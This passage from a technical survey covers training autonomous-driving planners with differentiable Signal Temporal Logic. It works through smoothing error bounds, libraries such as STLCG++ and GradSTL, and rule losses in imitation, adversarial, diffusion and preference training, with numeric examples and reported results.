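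where $\beta$ is the sharpness. The derivative of the smooth minimum with respect to $x_i$ is $e^{-\beta x_i}$ divided by the sum of all such terms. These derivatives are positive and add up to 1, so they divide the gradient among the time steps and give the lowest margins the largest shares.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap margin (m) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 | |
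| Gradient share, exact minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Gradient share, $\beta = 10$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Gradient share, $\beta = 1$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.11 | −0.98 |

At $\beta = 10$ the smoothing has no visible effect on this trace, because only margins within a few tenths of a metre of the lowest one get a noticeable share of the gradient. In the example with two rules, whose scores differ by only 0.1, the same $\beta$ gives the speed limit 27% of the gradient. The right $\beta$ therefore depends on the scale of the margins. If a developer divides all distances by 200 metres, as Gressenbuch and Althoff do, $\beta = 10$ spreads the gradient almost evenly over the five steps.

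Smoothing also shifts the score. The sum of $n$ exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most $n$ times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ gives the bounds that Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, state as a lemma:

$$\max(x) \le \widetilde{\max}(x) \le \max(x) + \frac{\ln n}{\beta}, \qquad \min(x) - \frac{\ln n}{\beta} \le \widetilde{\min}(x) \le \min(x).$$

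The error is largest when all the values are equal. For ten time steps and $\beta = 10$, it is $\ln(10)/10$, or about 0.23. This is enough to reverse a verdict in either direction:

- If every margin is +0.1, the trajectory keeps an "always" rule. The smooth minimum is 0.1 − 0.23 = −0.13, so the score marks a kept rule as broken.
- If every margin is −0.05, the trajectory breaks an "eventually" rule. The smooth maximum is −0.05 + 0.23 = +0.18, so the score marks a broken rule as kept.

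The error on "always" makes the planner more cautious than the rule requires, because training keeps widening a gap that is already wide enough. The error on "eventually" is worse, because if the loss is zero for every positive score, training stops while the car still breaks the rule, for example by failing to halt within five seconds.

The simplest protection is to require a margin $\gamma$ by using the loss $\max(0, \gamma - \tilde\rho)$, which is zero only when the smoothed robustness $\tilde\rho$ is at least $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is greater than $\ln(n)/\beta$, a trajectory with zero loss satisfies an "eventually" rule at the sampled steps. In a nested formula, the errors of the nested maxima can add up, so the margin must exceed their total. Another common practice, which Kapoor and colleagues mention, is to start training with a low sharpness and raise it towards the end.

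"Temperature" has opposite meanings in different papers. Kapoor and colleagues use it for the sharpness itself, so a high temperature gives a close approximation, while Luo and colleagues use it for $1/\beta$, so a low temperature gives a close approximation.

### Scores that keep the correct sign

Another smooth maximum is the average of the values weighted by $e^{\beta x_i}$, often called softmax. It is exact when all values are equal, so it gets both examples above right. But a weighted average can never exceed the true maximum or fall below the true minimum, so it errs in the opposite direction from log-sum-exp. It can therefore score an "always" rule too high. If nine margins are +0.1 and one is −0.05, the weighted average at $\beta = 10$ is +0.05, although the trajectory breaks the rule.

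Using log-sum-exp for every minimum and the weighted average for every maximum ensures that the smoothed score never exceeds the exact score, provided that "not" applies only to single predicates. A positive smoothed score then guarantees that the sampled trajectory satisfies the formula, but a trajectory with a negative score may also satisfy it.

Uzun and Açıkmeşe use a function from earlier work that has the correct sign in both directions. For "and" and, over sampled steps, for "always", it is

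$$h(y) = \sqrt{\Big(c^n + \prod_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,y_i)^2\Big)^{1/n}} \;-\; \sqrt{c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(0,y_i)^2},$$

with a small constant $c > 0$. If every margin is positive, the second root equals $\sqrt{c}$ and the first is larger, so the score is positive. If any margin is negative, the product is zero, the first root equals $\sqrt{c}$ and the second is larger, so the score is negative. The version for "or" and "eventually" is $-h(-y)$. The table compares the methods, with $\beta = 10$ and $c = 0.001$.

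| Rule and margins | Correct verdict | Exact | Log-sum-exp | Weighted average | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always, ten at +0.1 | kept | +0.100 | −0.130 | +0.100 | +0.068 |
| Always, nine at +0.1 and one at −0.05 | broken | −0.050 | −0.160 | +0.050 | −0.004 |
| Eventually, ten at −0.05 | broken | −0.050 | +0.180 | −0.050 | −0.018 |

The gradient of $h$ is also more even. When a trajectory breaks an "always" rule, the violating steps share the gradient in proportion to their violations. When it keeps the rule, every step gets a share, and the steps with the smallest margins get the most. However, the score no longer has a physical meaning, since a violation of 0.05 gets a score of −0.004 in the second row. Uzun and Açıkmeşe use $h$ to optimise individual trajectories, not to train a network, so their work doesn't establish that $h$ trains a planner better than log-sum-exp.

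### Software that differentiates a formula

The library STLCG, by Karen Leung, Nikos Aréchiga and Marco Pavone, turns a formula into a computation graph, a record of every arithmetic operation between the trajectory and the score. The graph runs from the predicates to the outermost operator. A deep-learning framework such as PyTorch can then work backwards through it to compute the score's gradient automatically.

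Each operator must return a value for every starting time, because an outer operator may need them all. STLCG computes these values recurrently, from the end of the trajectory to the beginning. For "always keep the gap" in the five-step trace, it starts with 1.2 at step 5, takes the minimum of 1.2 and −0.6 at step 4, and carries −0.6 back to step 1. Each operation depends on the previous result, which makes long trajectories slow to process.

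Kapoor and colleagues removed the waiting in STLCG++. Their program copies the signal into a table with one column per starting time, masks the entries outside the rule's time window, and takes the minimum or maximum of all columns at once. For the rule "always keep the gap from now until two steps later", the table looks like this:

| Step | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 | From step 4 | From step 5 |
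|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | – | – |
| 4 | – | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | – |
| 5 | – | – | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

In the last two columns, the time window runs past the end of the trajectory, and the library fills the missing entries with a value that the user chooses. The results shown come from repeating the last value. This choice can greatly change the score. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, an "eventually" rule evaluated at the last step scores 7 if the padding repeats the last value and −100,000 if it is a large negative number. Time windows will often run past the end of the trajectory when a planner has a short horizon.

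They timed both libraries on six formulas and signals of up to 512 steps. On a graphics processor (GPU), STLCG++ took around 95% less time than STLCG in JAX and around 85% less in PyTorch. It was usually faster on an ordinary processor too, but the "until" formula took about nine times as long as with STLCG in JAX, because "until" needs a three-dimensional table. These figures are medians over different signal lengths. STLCG's computing time grows with signal length, while that of STLCG++ on a GPU hardly changes, except for "until". The gain is therefore probably smaller for a plan of a few dozen steps.

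Masking also corrects an error in the weighted average. If a program averages two equal values and then averages the result with a third equal value, the gradient shares are ¼, ¼ and ½ instead of a third each. With ten values, the first two each get a share of only 1/512. STLCG works backwards in time, so these are the last two steps of the trajectory. Log-sum-exp does not have this problem, because combining the values one at a time gives the same result as combining them all at once.

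STLCG++ can also compute gradients for the limits of a rule's time window. This is useful for fitting a rule to data, but a traffic rule's window should stay fixed while the planner trains, because weakening the rule by changing its window is often easier than obeying it. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' examples, a program optimised both a path and the time it had to spend in a target region, and the required time shrank from 68% to 47% of the total.

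### What GradSTL proves

STLCG and STLCG++ both assume equal time steps. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *GradSTL* and checked their mathematics with Isabelle, the theorem prover Rizaldi and colleagues had used for traffic rules. Isabelle also generated the code from the checked definitions, which avoided the mistakes a programmer could make when translating them by hand.

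GradSTL comes with two proven theorems. The first states that the program's derivative is the true derivative of the smoothed score. The second states that if the score's limit is positive as the smoothing tends to zero, the trajectory satisfies the formula, and if the limit is negative, the trajectory violates it. Neither theorem guarantees that the score has the correct sign at the smoothing used in training. GradSTL smooths with log-sum-exp, so both wrong verdicts from the ten-step examples can occur in fully verified code. The proofs also don't cover whether the predicates match the law, or the network that learns from the score.

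GradSTL's score can also differ in size from standard robustness because its definition of "always" compares margins with times. Suppose a speed limit applies from now on, and half a second later the car exceeds it by 5 m/s. Without smoothing, that moment contributes the larger of −0.5 (the time since the rule began) and −5 (the speed margin), which is −0.5. The negative sign correctly indicates a violation, but slowing down slightly doesn't change the score, so this violation produces no gradient. A hand-written score with fewer proofs could be easier to train on. In Chevallier and colleagues' test, the program adjusted the path of a simulated medical robot in a room until it satisfied its formula. The test involved no driving and no network that had to handle new situations.

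### Conditions that block the gradient

Smoothing the logical operators does not help if a predicate returns only true or false. The score of a yes-or-no test stays constant until the answer flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This is harmless for conditions the planner can't influence, such as the colour of a traffic light, but for conditions such as "the cars overlap" or "the car is in the junction", it removes the gradient that training needs.

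Luo and colleagues found this problem in ordinary geometry software, which uses case distinctions to decide whether two shapes touch. For each edge, their replacement projects both shapes onto a line perpendicular to that edge and computes how far the projections overlap. It takes the smallest overlap as the depth of the collision. If two parallel cars, each 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, have centres 3 metres apart along the road and 1.5 metres apart across it, their projections overlap by 1.5 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The depth is therefore 0.5 metres, and the gradient pushes the cars apart sideways. For shapes that don't touch, the program samples points along the outlines and computes a smooth distance, so there is a gradient even before a collision.

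Luo and colleagues prove that their smoothed scores for relations such as "left of" never exceed the exact ones. Their scores for distance and overlap can be slightly too high, but the error shrinks with less smoothing and denser sampling. The theorem covers only predicates, so applying an "eventually" operator to them can still make the score too high. They tested the method on robot manipulation, but cars are also usually represented as rectangles on a plane.

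### Violations between time steps

A score based on sampled steps does not cover what happens between them. At 20 m/s with 0.2-second steps, a car moves 4 metres per step. It can be half a metre before a 3-metre pedestrian crossing at one step and half a metre past it at the next. The rule "never be on the crossing while the light is red" then scores as kept, although the car drove over the crossing.

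Training can produce such plans. If the score rises towards the nearer edge of the crossing, and a sampled position lies 2 metres into the crossing, the gradient moves that position forwards. The network learns to plan for the car to be past the crossing by the time of the sample, perhaps by driving faster. Fainekos and Pappas's condition for extending robustness to continuous motion excludes this case, because the car moves further between samples than its margin allows.

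Shorter steps and a safety buffer around the crossing both reduce the problem. GradSTL allows irregular steps, so a developer can sample more densely near a junction. Uzun and Açıkmeşe instead add a variable to the equations of motion that accumulates the squared violation over time. The numerical integration that computes the car's motion also updates this variable between planning steps, so its final value is zero only if no violation occurred, up to the accuracy of the integration. They also point out that sampling can make an "eventually" rule too strict, since the required event may happen between two samples.

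### Backpropagating through a vehicle model

A network that outputs controls needs a vehicle model to turn them into a trajectory. The training program starts from a state, applies the controls one after another, and scores the resulting trajectory. It then backpropagates from the score through the vehicle's motion and the controls to the network's weights.

A small example shows the calculation. The ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s, 5 metres behind a car that keeps a speed of 8 m/s. The network outputs three accelerations $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$, one per second, and all are zero at first. With the model

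$$v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t, \qquad \text{gap}_{t+1} = \text{gap}_t + 8 - v_t ,$$

the gap shrinks from 5 to 3, 1 and −1 metres. The rule "always keep a positive gap" therefore scores −1. Written in terms of the controls, the last gap is $-1 - 2u_0 - u_1$, so the gradient is −2 for $u_0$, −1 for $u_1$ and 0 for $u_2$. Braking early counts twice as much as braking a second later, and the last control comes too late to matter.

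If the program moves the controls by 0.4 times the gradient, they become −0.8, −0.4 and 0. The gaps are now 5, 3, 1.8 and 1 metres, and the plan satisfies the rule. In real training, the program changes the network's weights instead of the controls, using many starting states at once. Only one time step determined the score, but the exact minimum still worked well here because the vehicle model passed that step's gradient back to the earlier controls.

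### A planner trained on stop signs, red lights and a car ahead

In *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, Meng and Fan (2023) trained a network this way without demonstrations or rewards. One of their six tasks is driving through junctions. The route and steering are given, and the network controls only the acceleration. Its inputs are the car's position and speed, the distance and speed of the car ahead, a timer, and flags for the type of junction and for an order to give way.

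The planner needs a timer because it replans at every step. Suppose a rule requires the car to wait for the next second before going. If the planner evaluates this rule every tenth of a second, the wait starts again each time and the car never leaves. Meng and Fan therefore include the elapsed time in the state and write the rule in terms of this timer.

The formula contains three rules:

- **Stop sign:** the timer must exceed 1 second within the planning horizon, and the car must stay before the junction if it has to give way.
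- **Red light:** at every step, either the light is green or the car is outside the junction.
- **Car ahead:** the gap must always be positive.

These rules are looser than they sound. The stop-sign timer runs while the car is in a zone of length 1 before the junction, even if the car is moving. If the unit is metres, a car rolling through at 0.9 m/s spends 1.1 seconds there and satisfies the rule without stopping. The third rule forbids a collision but doesn't require a safe distance. The red-light rule is stricter than usual law in one respect, because a car that enters on green breaks it if the light changes before the car leaves.

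The printed formula also limits how low a violation can score, as the yes-or-no condition did in the earlier red-light example. Meng and Fan suggest scoring a flag $I$, which is 0 or 1, as $I - 0.5$. A red-light violation therefore never scores below −0.5, and a plan that ends far inside the junction gets no gradient from this rule. The network still learned the rules fairly well, perhaps because enough plans ended near the line or because the software scores flags differently.

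At each training step, the program takes starting states from a set of 50,000 random states, and the network outputs a complete sequence of controls for each. The program simulates the controls with the vehicle model, computes the smoothed robustness with a sharpness of 500, and averages the loss $\max(0, 0.5 - \tilde\rho)$. The margin of 0.5 stops the network from improving easy cases further while harder ones still fail. A second loss term can reward progress towards a goal. Across the six tasks, a plan covers 10 to 25 steps of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and training takes 2 to 12 hours on one GPU.

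With these settings, about 95.7% of the plans satisfied the driving formula in validation. Meng and Fan also varied the sharpness. The table's second column gives the error bound for 25 steps.

| Sharpness | Largest error, $\ln(25)/\beta$ | Validation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 54.2% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 94.6% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 95.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 95.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 95.6% |

At a sharpness of 1, the error can be several times the required margin, which probably explains the poor result. At 10,000, the smooth minimum is practically exact and sends almost the whole gradient to a single step, yet the network did just as well. This experiment therefore gives little evidence that the gradient must be spread over many steps. The vehicle model and the large number of different starting states may already have compensated for concentrating the gradient on one step. A planner that outputs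 positions directly does not get the benefit of the vehicle model.

The margin made a clearer difference, raising the validation rate from 78.8% without one to 91.2% with a margin of 0.1. A network trained to only just satisfy the rules will break some of them in states it has not seen. The number of starting states also mattered, with a validation rate of 83.6% for 800 states and 66.3% for 200.

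### Comparison with other methods and the backup policy

In the driving test, 20 cars drove through 20 junctions. At each step the planner predicted a sequence of controls, executed the first one and planned again. Meng and Fan cut the driven trajectories into short segments, one starting at each step, and counted the share that satisfied the whole formula. This differs from the share of stop signs or red lights obeyed, because a single offence can make several segments fail and uneventful driving adds many that pass.

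They compared the network with reinforcement learning under three kinds of reward, two other methods that learn a model of the environment, and classical planners, which search for a new plan at every step. The best classical planner on the driving task was a mixed-integer solver, which treats the rules as exact yes-or-no constraints and scored 83%. The network scored higher and computed its plans 10 to 100 times faster than the classical planners. But the best reinforcement-learning agent satisfied the formula about 3 percentage points more often than the network, so the experiment doesn't show that gradients through a vehicle model work better than rewards for driving. The network's large advantages came on other tasks, such as robot navigation, where it beat most of the alternatives by 45 points.

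A backup policy takes over when the network's predicted trajectory violates the formula. It divides the control range into a few levels and tries every combination for the first step or steps. The network extends each combination into a full plan, and the backup policy picks the plan with the highest robustness. If no plan satisfies all the rules, the policy searches for one that satisfies at least the safety rules, trying combinations over more steps if necessary. With 10 levels, three steps already require 1,000 plans.

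The backup policy narrowed the gap with the best reinforcement-learning agent to 1.7 points. It had a much larger effect in a ship-steering test with obstacles unlike those in training, where it raised the safety rate from 6% to 100% and satisfaction of the full formula from 54% to 85%. Meng and Fan did not report a comparable test with unfamiliar traffic.

They also derive a probability that the search finds a valid plan, but this probability falls quickly as plans get longer. Suppose accelerations range from −8 to 8 m/s², the search uses 10 levels, and a valid plan tolerates an error of 0.5 m/s² at each step. The formula then gives 50% for a one-step plan and 0.1% for a ten-step plan.

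### What the vehicle model and the traffic assume

The gradients, the training loss and the backup policy's check all rely on the same vehicle model. In the driving task, this model is a point that accelerates exactly as commanded. Real brakes take time to act, and at 15 m/s a delay of 0.3 seconds carries the car 4.5 metres further. A plan that stops just before the line in the model would then leave the real car in the junction. A planner that also steers needs a model with a heading, such as the one Meng and Fan use for their navigation robot, and errors in that heading add to the errors in position.

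The planner also needs a model of the other cars. Meng and Fan give no equation for the speed of the car ahead, so it probably stays constant within each plan. In the three-second example, the improved plan kept a gap of 1 metre behind a car driving at a constant 8 m/s. If that car slows by 2 m/s every second instead, the same plan gives a gap of −5 metres, which is a collision. Replanning helps because the planner soon observes the lower speed, but it can't undo the distance the car has already covered.

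Scripted cars also don't respond to the ego vehicle, so the gradient doesn't include the planner's effect on other drivers, such as making a car behind brake after a lane change. The same is true when developers add a rule loss to an imitation objective and score the plans against recorded traffic. In Meng and Fan's test, the cars can't cut in because each follows a given route and controls only its speed.

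The planner also has information that a real one would often lack. Its timer gives the current phase of the traffic light, so it can work out when the light will change and time its arrival, whereas a camera would show only that the light is red. All the other inputs are also exact, so a low loss in this setting doesn't show how the planner would drive if it misjudged a gap or failed to detect a stop sign.

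## Imitation learning that takes the rules into account

The simplest way to bring traffic rules into imitation learning is to add a rule loss to the imitation loss:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + w \cdot \max(0,\ \gamma - \tilde\rho),$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is the smoothed robustness of the planned trajectory, $\gamma$ the required margin and $w$ the weight of the rule. If the human kept the rule by at least $\gamma$, a perfect copy of the human brings both terms to zero, and the weight hardly matters. The terms conflict where the demonstrator broke the rule or only just kept it.

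### When the demonstrator broke the rule

Suppose a human followed the car ahead 4 metres closer than the safe distance, and the planner only has to choose the gap margin $m$. With $\gamma = 0$, the loss is $(m+4)^2 + w \cdot \max(0,-m)$. The table shows the margin that minimises this loss and the one that minimises a variant in which the rule loss is squared.

| Weight $w$ | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
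|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best margin, plain rule loss (m) | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best margin, squared rule loss (m) | −4 | −1.33 | −0.57 | −0.44 | −0.19 |

The planner tailgates nearly as badly as the human when the weight is 2. Raising the weight to 8 makes it keep the safe distance, 4 metres further back than the human drove, as the developer wanted.

But the same weight also applies in other scenes. Suppose another driver crossed a solid line by 1.5 metres to get round a broken-down car. By the same calculation, a weight of 3 is enough to stop the planner from copying that manoeuvre, so a planner trained with a weight of 8 stays behind the line. It then has to stop, or it plans to squeeze past the car with too little room. No single weight both corrects the tailgating and lets the planner copy the sensible detour. The developer can write the exception into the formula or give each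 rule its own weight, but both options bring back the problems of missing exceptions and conflicting rules.

The squared rule loss never reaches compliance in this example, because its gradient shrinks with the violation while the imitation loss still pushes toward violating the rule. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) trains a driving planner with a smooth version of this squared penalty. Adding a margin would help in the example. With $\gamma = 0.2$ metres and a weight of 20, the best gap margin is exactly 0.

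The same planner also divides each rule's total cost by a running average of its size, with a floor of 0.001. If the average cost is 0.5 for speeding and 0.005 for crossing a solid line, the two rules count about equally after the division. This removes the problem of mixed units, but it also gives a rarely broken rule as much weight as a frequently broken one, however serious either is. As the planner gets better at keeping a rule, the remaining violations of that rule count for more.

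### The combined loss against a discriminator

*Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Using Generative Adversarial Network* (Li, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) tests the combined loss on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. Its network predicts where other vehicles will drive, so it has to predict violations as well as lawful driving. The formula requires a vehicle to stay within 2 metres of the lane centre and to drive slower than 1 m/s if a stop area is within 10 metres ahead.

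In the training data, 80.4% of samples satisfied the formula. Some of the rest were probably lawful too, because stop areas include traffic lights of any colour and the formula uses the distance at the start of the six-second prediction. To satisfy the formula, a car 9 metres before a green light would have to crawl for all six seconds and would not reach the light.

As an alternative, Li and colleagues tested a generative adversarial network. It trains a generator, which produces trajectories, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from recorded ones. They gave the discriminator the robustness of the formula and of each of its parts at every time step. If recorded drivers usually slow down near crossings, the discriminator can more easily spot trajectories from a generator that never does, so the generator should learn to slow down about as often as the drivers. During training,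 Li and colleagues randomly hid some of the robustness values so that the discriminator would not rely on just a few of them.

| Training | Average error (m) | Error at 6 s (m) | Spread of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2.83 | 6.33 | 1.11 |
| Rule loss | 2.91 | 6.77 | 0.67 |
| Rule scores in the discriminator | 2.53 | 5.74 | 0.83 |

The errors are distances between the recorded trajectory and the best of three sampled predictions, measured in about 4,000 validation cases. The rule loss reduced the largest errors but slightly increased the average error, and it narrowed the range of predictions the most. Li and colleagues therefore recommend the rule loss for rules that drivers rarely break, such as staying on the road, and the discriminator for rules they often break, such as the speed limit.

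For a planner, the opposite recommendation may well be better. A perfect discriminator trains the generator to break rules as often as people do, and the developer wants to lower that rate. The experiment can't settle this because it measured closeness to human driving, not rule compliance. Both versions use the rules only in training, because the generator runs alone afterwards.

*Differentiable Logic Layer for Rule Guided Trajectory Prediction* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, keeps the rules in the network. A base network makes a first prediction, and an extra layer adjusts the trajectory to raise its robustness. Training backpropagates through this adjustment, so it updates both the base network and the rule parameters. The layer also runs after training, when it can report how well a prediction satisfies each rule. The method improved predictions on nuScenes. A developer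 using it for a planner would have to freeze the rule parameters, because training could otherwise loosen a speed limit to fit drivers who ignored it.

### Collecting new demonstrations

Developers can also change the data instead of the loss. The crudest way is to discard every demonstration that breaks a rule. On the nuScenes samples above, this would remove about a fifth of the data. It would remove the most from situations where people find the rule hard or inconvenient to follow, leaving the planner few examples of those situations to learn from.

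*Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning* (Shah, DeCastro and colleagues, 2023) uses temporal-logic formulas to decide where to collect more training data. The method looks for situations in which the learner and the expert satisfy different formulas, rather than for violations as such, because the aim is to copy the expert, mistakes included. One intended use is to model a student driver.

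The test took place at a four-way junction in the driving simulator CARLA, where another car might rush through and ignore the traffic laws. Three properties describe each drive: no collision, no halt and no abrupt braking. Each can be true or false, so there are eight possible outcomes. The learner starts with 200 expert drives, and each round of collection then has three steps:

- The program runs the learner in 200 simulated situations. It picks half of them at random and searches for the other half with an optimiser that aims at outcomes it has rarely seen.
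- It selects 100 of these situations, favouring outcomes that the learner got wrong in the previous round. If the learner matched the expert in eight out of ten cases with some outcome, that outcome gets a weight of 0.2. If it matched five out of ten, the weight is 0.5.
- The expert drives the selected situations, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset.

The next table shows how often the learner reproduced the expert's outcome after two rounds. The expert here was a network trained on two hours of driving by a person told to cross as quickly as possible and avoid collisions if possible.

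| What the expert did | Test cases | Guided collection | Random collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision, halt or abrupt braking | 197 | 94% | 95% |
| Abrupt braking only | 20 | 50% | 0% |
| Collision and abrupt braking, no halt | 20 | 45% | 0% |
| Collision, halt and abrupt braking | 40 | 23% | 0% |

Guided collection made a large difference for rare outcomes and almost none for the most common one, although 45% of 20 cases is only nine drives. It also taught the learner to crash when the expert crashed. Training a lawful planner this way therefore requires an expert who follows the rules. Every mismatch is then a case in which the learner broke a rule that the expert kept, and the program collects lawful demonstrations for those cases. The formulas only affect which training data is collected, so the finished network runs without them.

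### Generating demonstrations by optimisation

A recording shows only one way of driving through a scene, so Meng and Fan (2025), in *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, computed additional trajectories for nuScenes. Their formula limits speed, distance to other vehicles, and position and heading in the lane. A student took four days to label all the recordings as lane keeping, a left lane change or a right lane change. A program then set the formula's thresholds for each scene so that the human driver's trajectory satisfied it with a robustness of zero.

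This calibration defines the rules so that the demonstrator never breaks them. If the driver's top speed was 14 m/s, the speed limit in that scene becomes 14 m/s, regardless of the posted limit, and if the driver tailgated, the required following distance shrinks to match. "Compliance" in this work therefore means staying within the limits of that driver's behavior, which may not have been legal.

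The program creates new trajectories by taking 64 random control sequences for each of the three manoeuvres and adjusting them by gradient descent until they satisfy the formula or the optimisation ends. A diffusion model then learns from the results. It generates a trajectory by starting with random noise and removing the noise in steps. The model receives the scene and the thresholds as inputs, so a user can ask for slower or more cautious driving.

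| Method, tested in open loop | Plans that satisfy the formula | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, recorded data | 7.8% | 0.08 |
| Diffusion model, augmented data | 5.0% | 0.08 |
| With a correction network trained for diversity | 44.2% | 0.17 |
| With a correction network trained on a rule loss | 57.3% | 0.17 |
| With the diversity-trained network and guidance | 54.4% | 0.79 |
| Direct optimisation without a learned model | 74.6% | 36.2 |

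The additional data made the plans more varied but did not raise compliance. Even direct optimisation satisfied the formula in only three quarters of cases, perhaps because some scenes have no lane to change into. Some of the added trajectories therefore probably broke the rules too.

The improvement came from components that use the rules at run time. The correction network changes a plan only if its robustness is negative, so the vehicle has to compute robustness on the road. Guidance raises the plan's robustness by gradient descent during the last five denoising steps. Of all the learned versions, the correction network trained with the ordinary rule loss had the highest compliance. Meng and Fan preferred the diversity-trained network because its lawful plans covered a wider range of manoeuvres, which matters more for simulating traffic than for driving one car.

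They also ran 26 difficult closed-loop trials, with the thresholds set to the loosest values in the training data. At each step, the car generated 64 plans and executed the first action of the most robust one.

| Method, tested in closed loop | Plans that satisfy the formula | Trials with a collision | Trials leaving the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 16.8% | 3 | 0 |
| With the correction network | 44.8% | 5 | 4 |
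| With the correction network and guidance | 76.3% | 2 | 0 |

The correction network nearly tripled the share of compliant plans, but the car crashed and left its lane more often. The two additional crashes in 26 trials could be chance. Still, the share of compliant plans is weak evidence of how the car drove, because it counts candidate plans, most of which the car never followed. Meng and Fan list the method's lack of guarantees as one of its limitations.

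### Training on pairs of lawful and unlawful trajectories

Imitation learning only gives a network examples of what to do. Preference training also shows it what to avoid, using pairs of trajectories for the same task, one that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a simulated quadcopter flying through warehouses rather than a car. Its network takes camera images, a written instruction and an STL formula that restricts the drone's position over time, and turns them into motion.

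The network first imitates 8,886 flights that satisfy their formulas. In a second stage, it trains on 13,494 matched pairs, each with one satisfying flight and one violating flight. The program measures how well the network reproduces each flight and compares the result with that of a frozen copy from the first stage. The loss pushes the difference between the two comparisons towards a fixed target.

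A loss based only on this difference can fall even as the network gets worse at flying lawfully. Suppose the error on both flights starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.6 on the satisfying flight and 0.9 on the violating one. The difference has grown by 0.3, which lowers the loss, even though the error on the satisfying flight has also grown. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever the error on the satisfying flight exceeds that of the frozen copy, as it does here by 0.1.

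| Training | Flights that satisfy the formula | Flights that complete the task | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formulas | 41.3% | 90.5% | −0.35 |
| Imitation of satisfying flights | 61.7% | 87.2% | 0.49 |
| Imitation and rule loss | 76.2% | 68.5% | 1.62 |
| Imitation and rule loss, double weight | 78.8% | 45.0% | 2.33 |
| Imitation and preference pairs | 82.0% | 89.0% | 0.81 |

These results are for formulas seen in training. For formulas with a new structure, preference training raised satisfaction from 56.8% to 82.0%.

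The two rows with a rule loss show the tradeoff in choosing its weight. Doubling the weight raised compliance by 2.6 points but lowered task success by 23.5 points. This rule loss had no hinge, so it rewarded additional robustness without limit, and training kept pushing the drone away from boundaries it already respected. The high mean robustness is consistent with this explanation. The loss at the start of this section stops rewarding robustness beyond the margin $\gamma$ and might have reduced task success much less, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

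Applying the method to cars would require two outcomes for each scene. A driving dataset contains only one, so a developer would have to produce the other in simulation or by optimisation, as Meng and Fan did. The network receives the formula as an input when the drone flies, but nothing in the system computes robustness or rejects a bad plan, so the network can still output a plan that violates the formula.

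### Planners that predict rule scores

Some planners choose from a list of candidate trajectories, and scores based on the rules can be used to train that choice. The best-known example is Hydra-MDP (2024), from NVIDIA and its partners, which uses a fixed set of several thousand trajectories. For each training scene, a program simulates every candidate and scores it for collisions, leaving the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. The network learns to predict these scores, and how closely each candidate resembles the human's trajectory, from its sensor data. On the road, it picks the candidate with the best combination of predicted scores. A successor, Hydra-MDP++ (2025), added scores for traffic lights and lane keeping.

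As an invented example, suppose the network gives a candidate that runs a red light 0.6 for resemblance to a human driver and 0.1 for obeying the light, and gives scores of 0.3 and 0.95 to a candidate that stops. Multiplying each pair gives 0.06 and 0.285, so the planner stops, even though the first candidate scored higher for resemblance to a human.

Ordinary programs compute these scores, but STL robustness could be used instead. The network learns the score as a label, so the formula doesn't have to be differentiable and can include yes-or-no predicates. The teacher can also use information that the car will never have, such as the exact future positions of the other vehicles in the recording. The drawback is that the planner relies on a predicted rule score, so if it doesn't detect a red light, it will predict a good score for driving on.

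*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) also combines trajectory classification with labels made from rules, but uses them to predict the trajectories of other road users. The model learns first from these synthetic labels and then from recordings, with a regularisation term that carries over what it learned from the labels. Such a network predicts lawful behaviour by default, but real data can override this.

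### Learning the rules from demonstrations

All of these methods need someone to write the rules. Two others infer them from the demonstrations.

*Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also trains a generator against a discriminator, but its discriminator is an STL formula. One network searches for a formula that expert trajectories satisfy and other trajectories violate. A policy network then learns to satisfy the formula through backpropagation, and its trajectories become negative examples for the next round. At a junction, the first formula might only require the car to stop at a red light. If the policy then stops 30 metres too early, the next formula must also exclude stopping that far back.

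A developer can read the inferred formula, add a known traffic rule by hand and retrain the policy. Adding rules is useful because a formula inferred from drivers who tailgate will allow tailgating. After training, the policy runs without the formula.

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns rules from the nuPlan recordings for scoring candidate trajectories. People design the predicates, 63 for conditions and 20 for actions, with the help of a language model. FLoRA learns their thresholds and how to combine them, so that the human trajectories score as high as possible. Without negative examples, the easiest solution is a trivial rule that is always true, such as "the car is comfortable or it is not". To prevent this, training gradually tightens the thresholds and favours "and" over "or". In a test on car-following scenes, every learned rule was trivial without these two measures,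 and none was trivial at the chosen settings.

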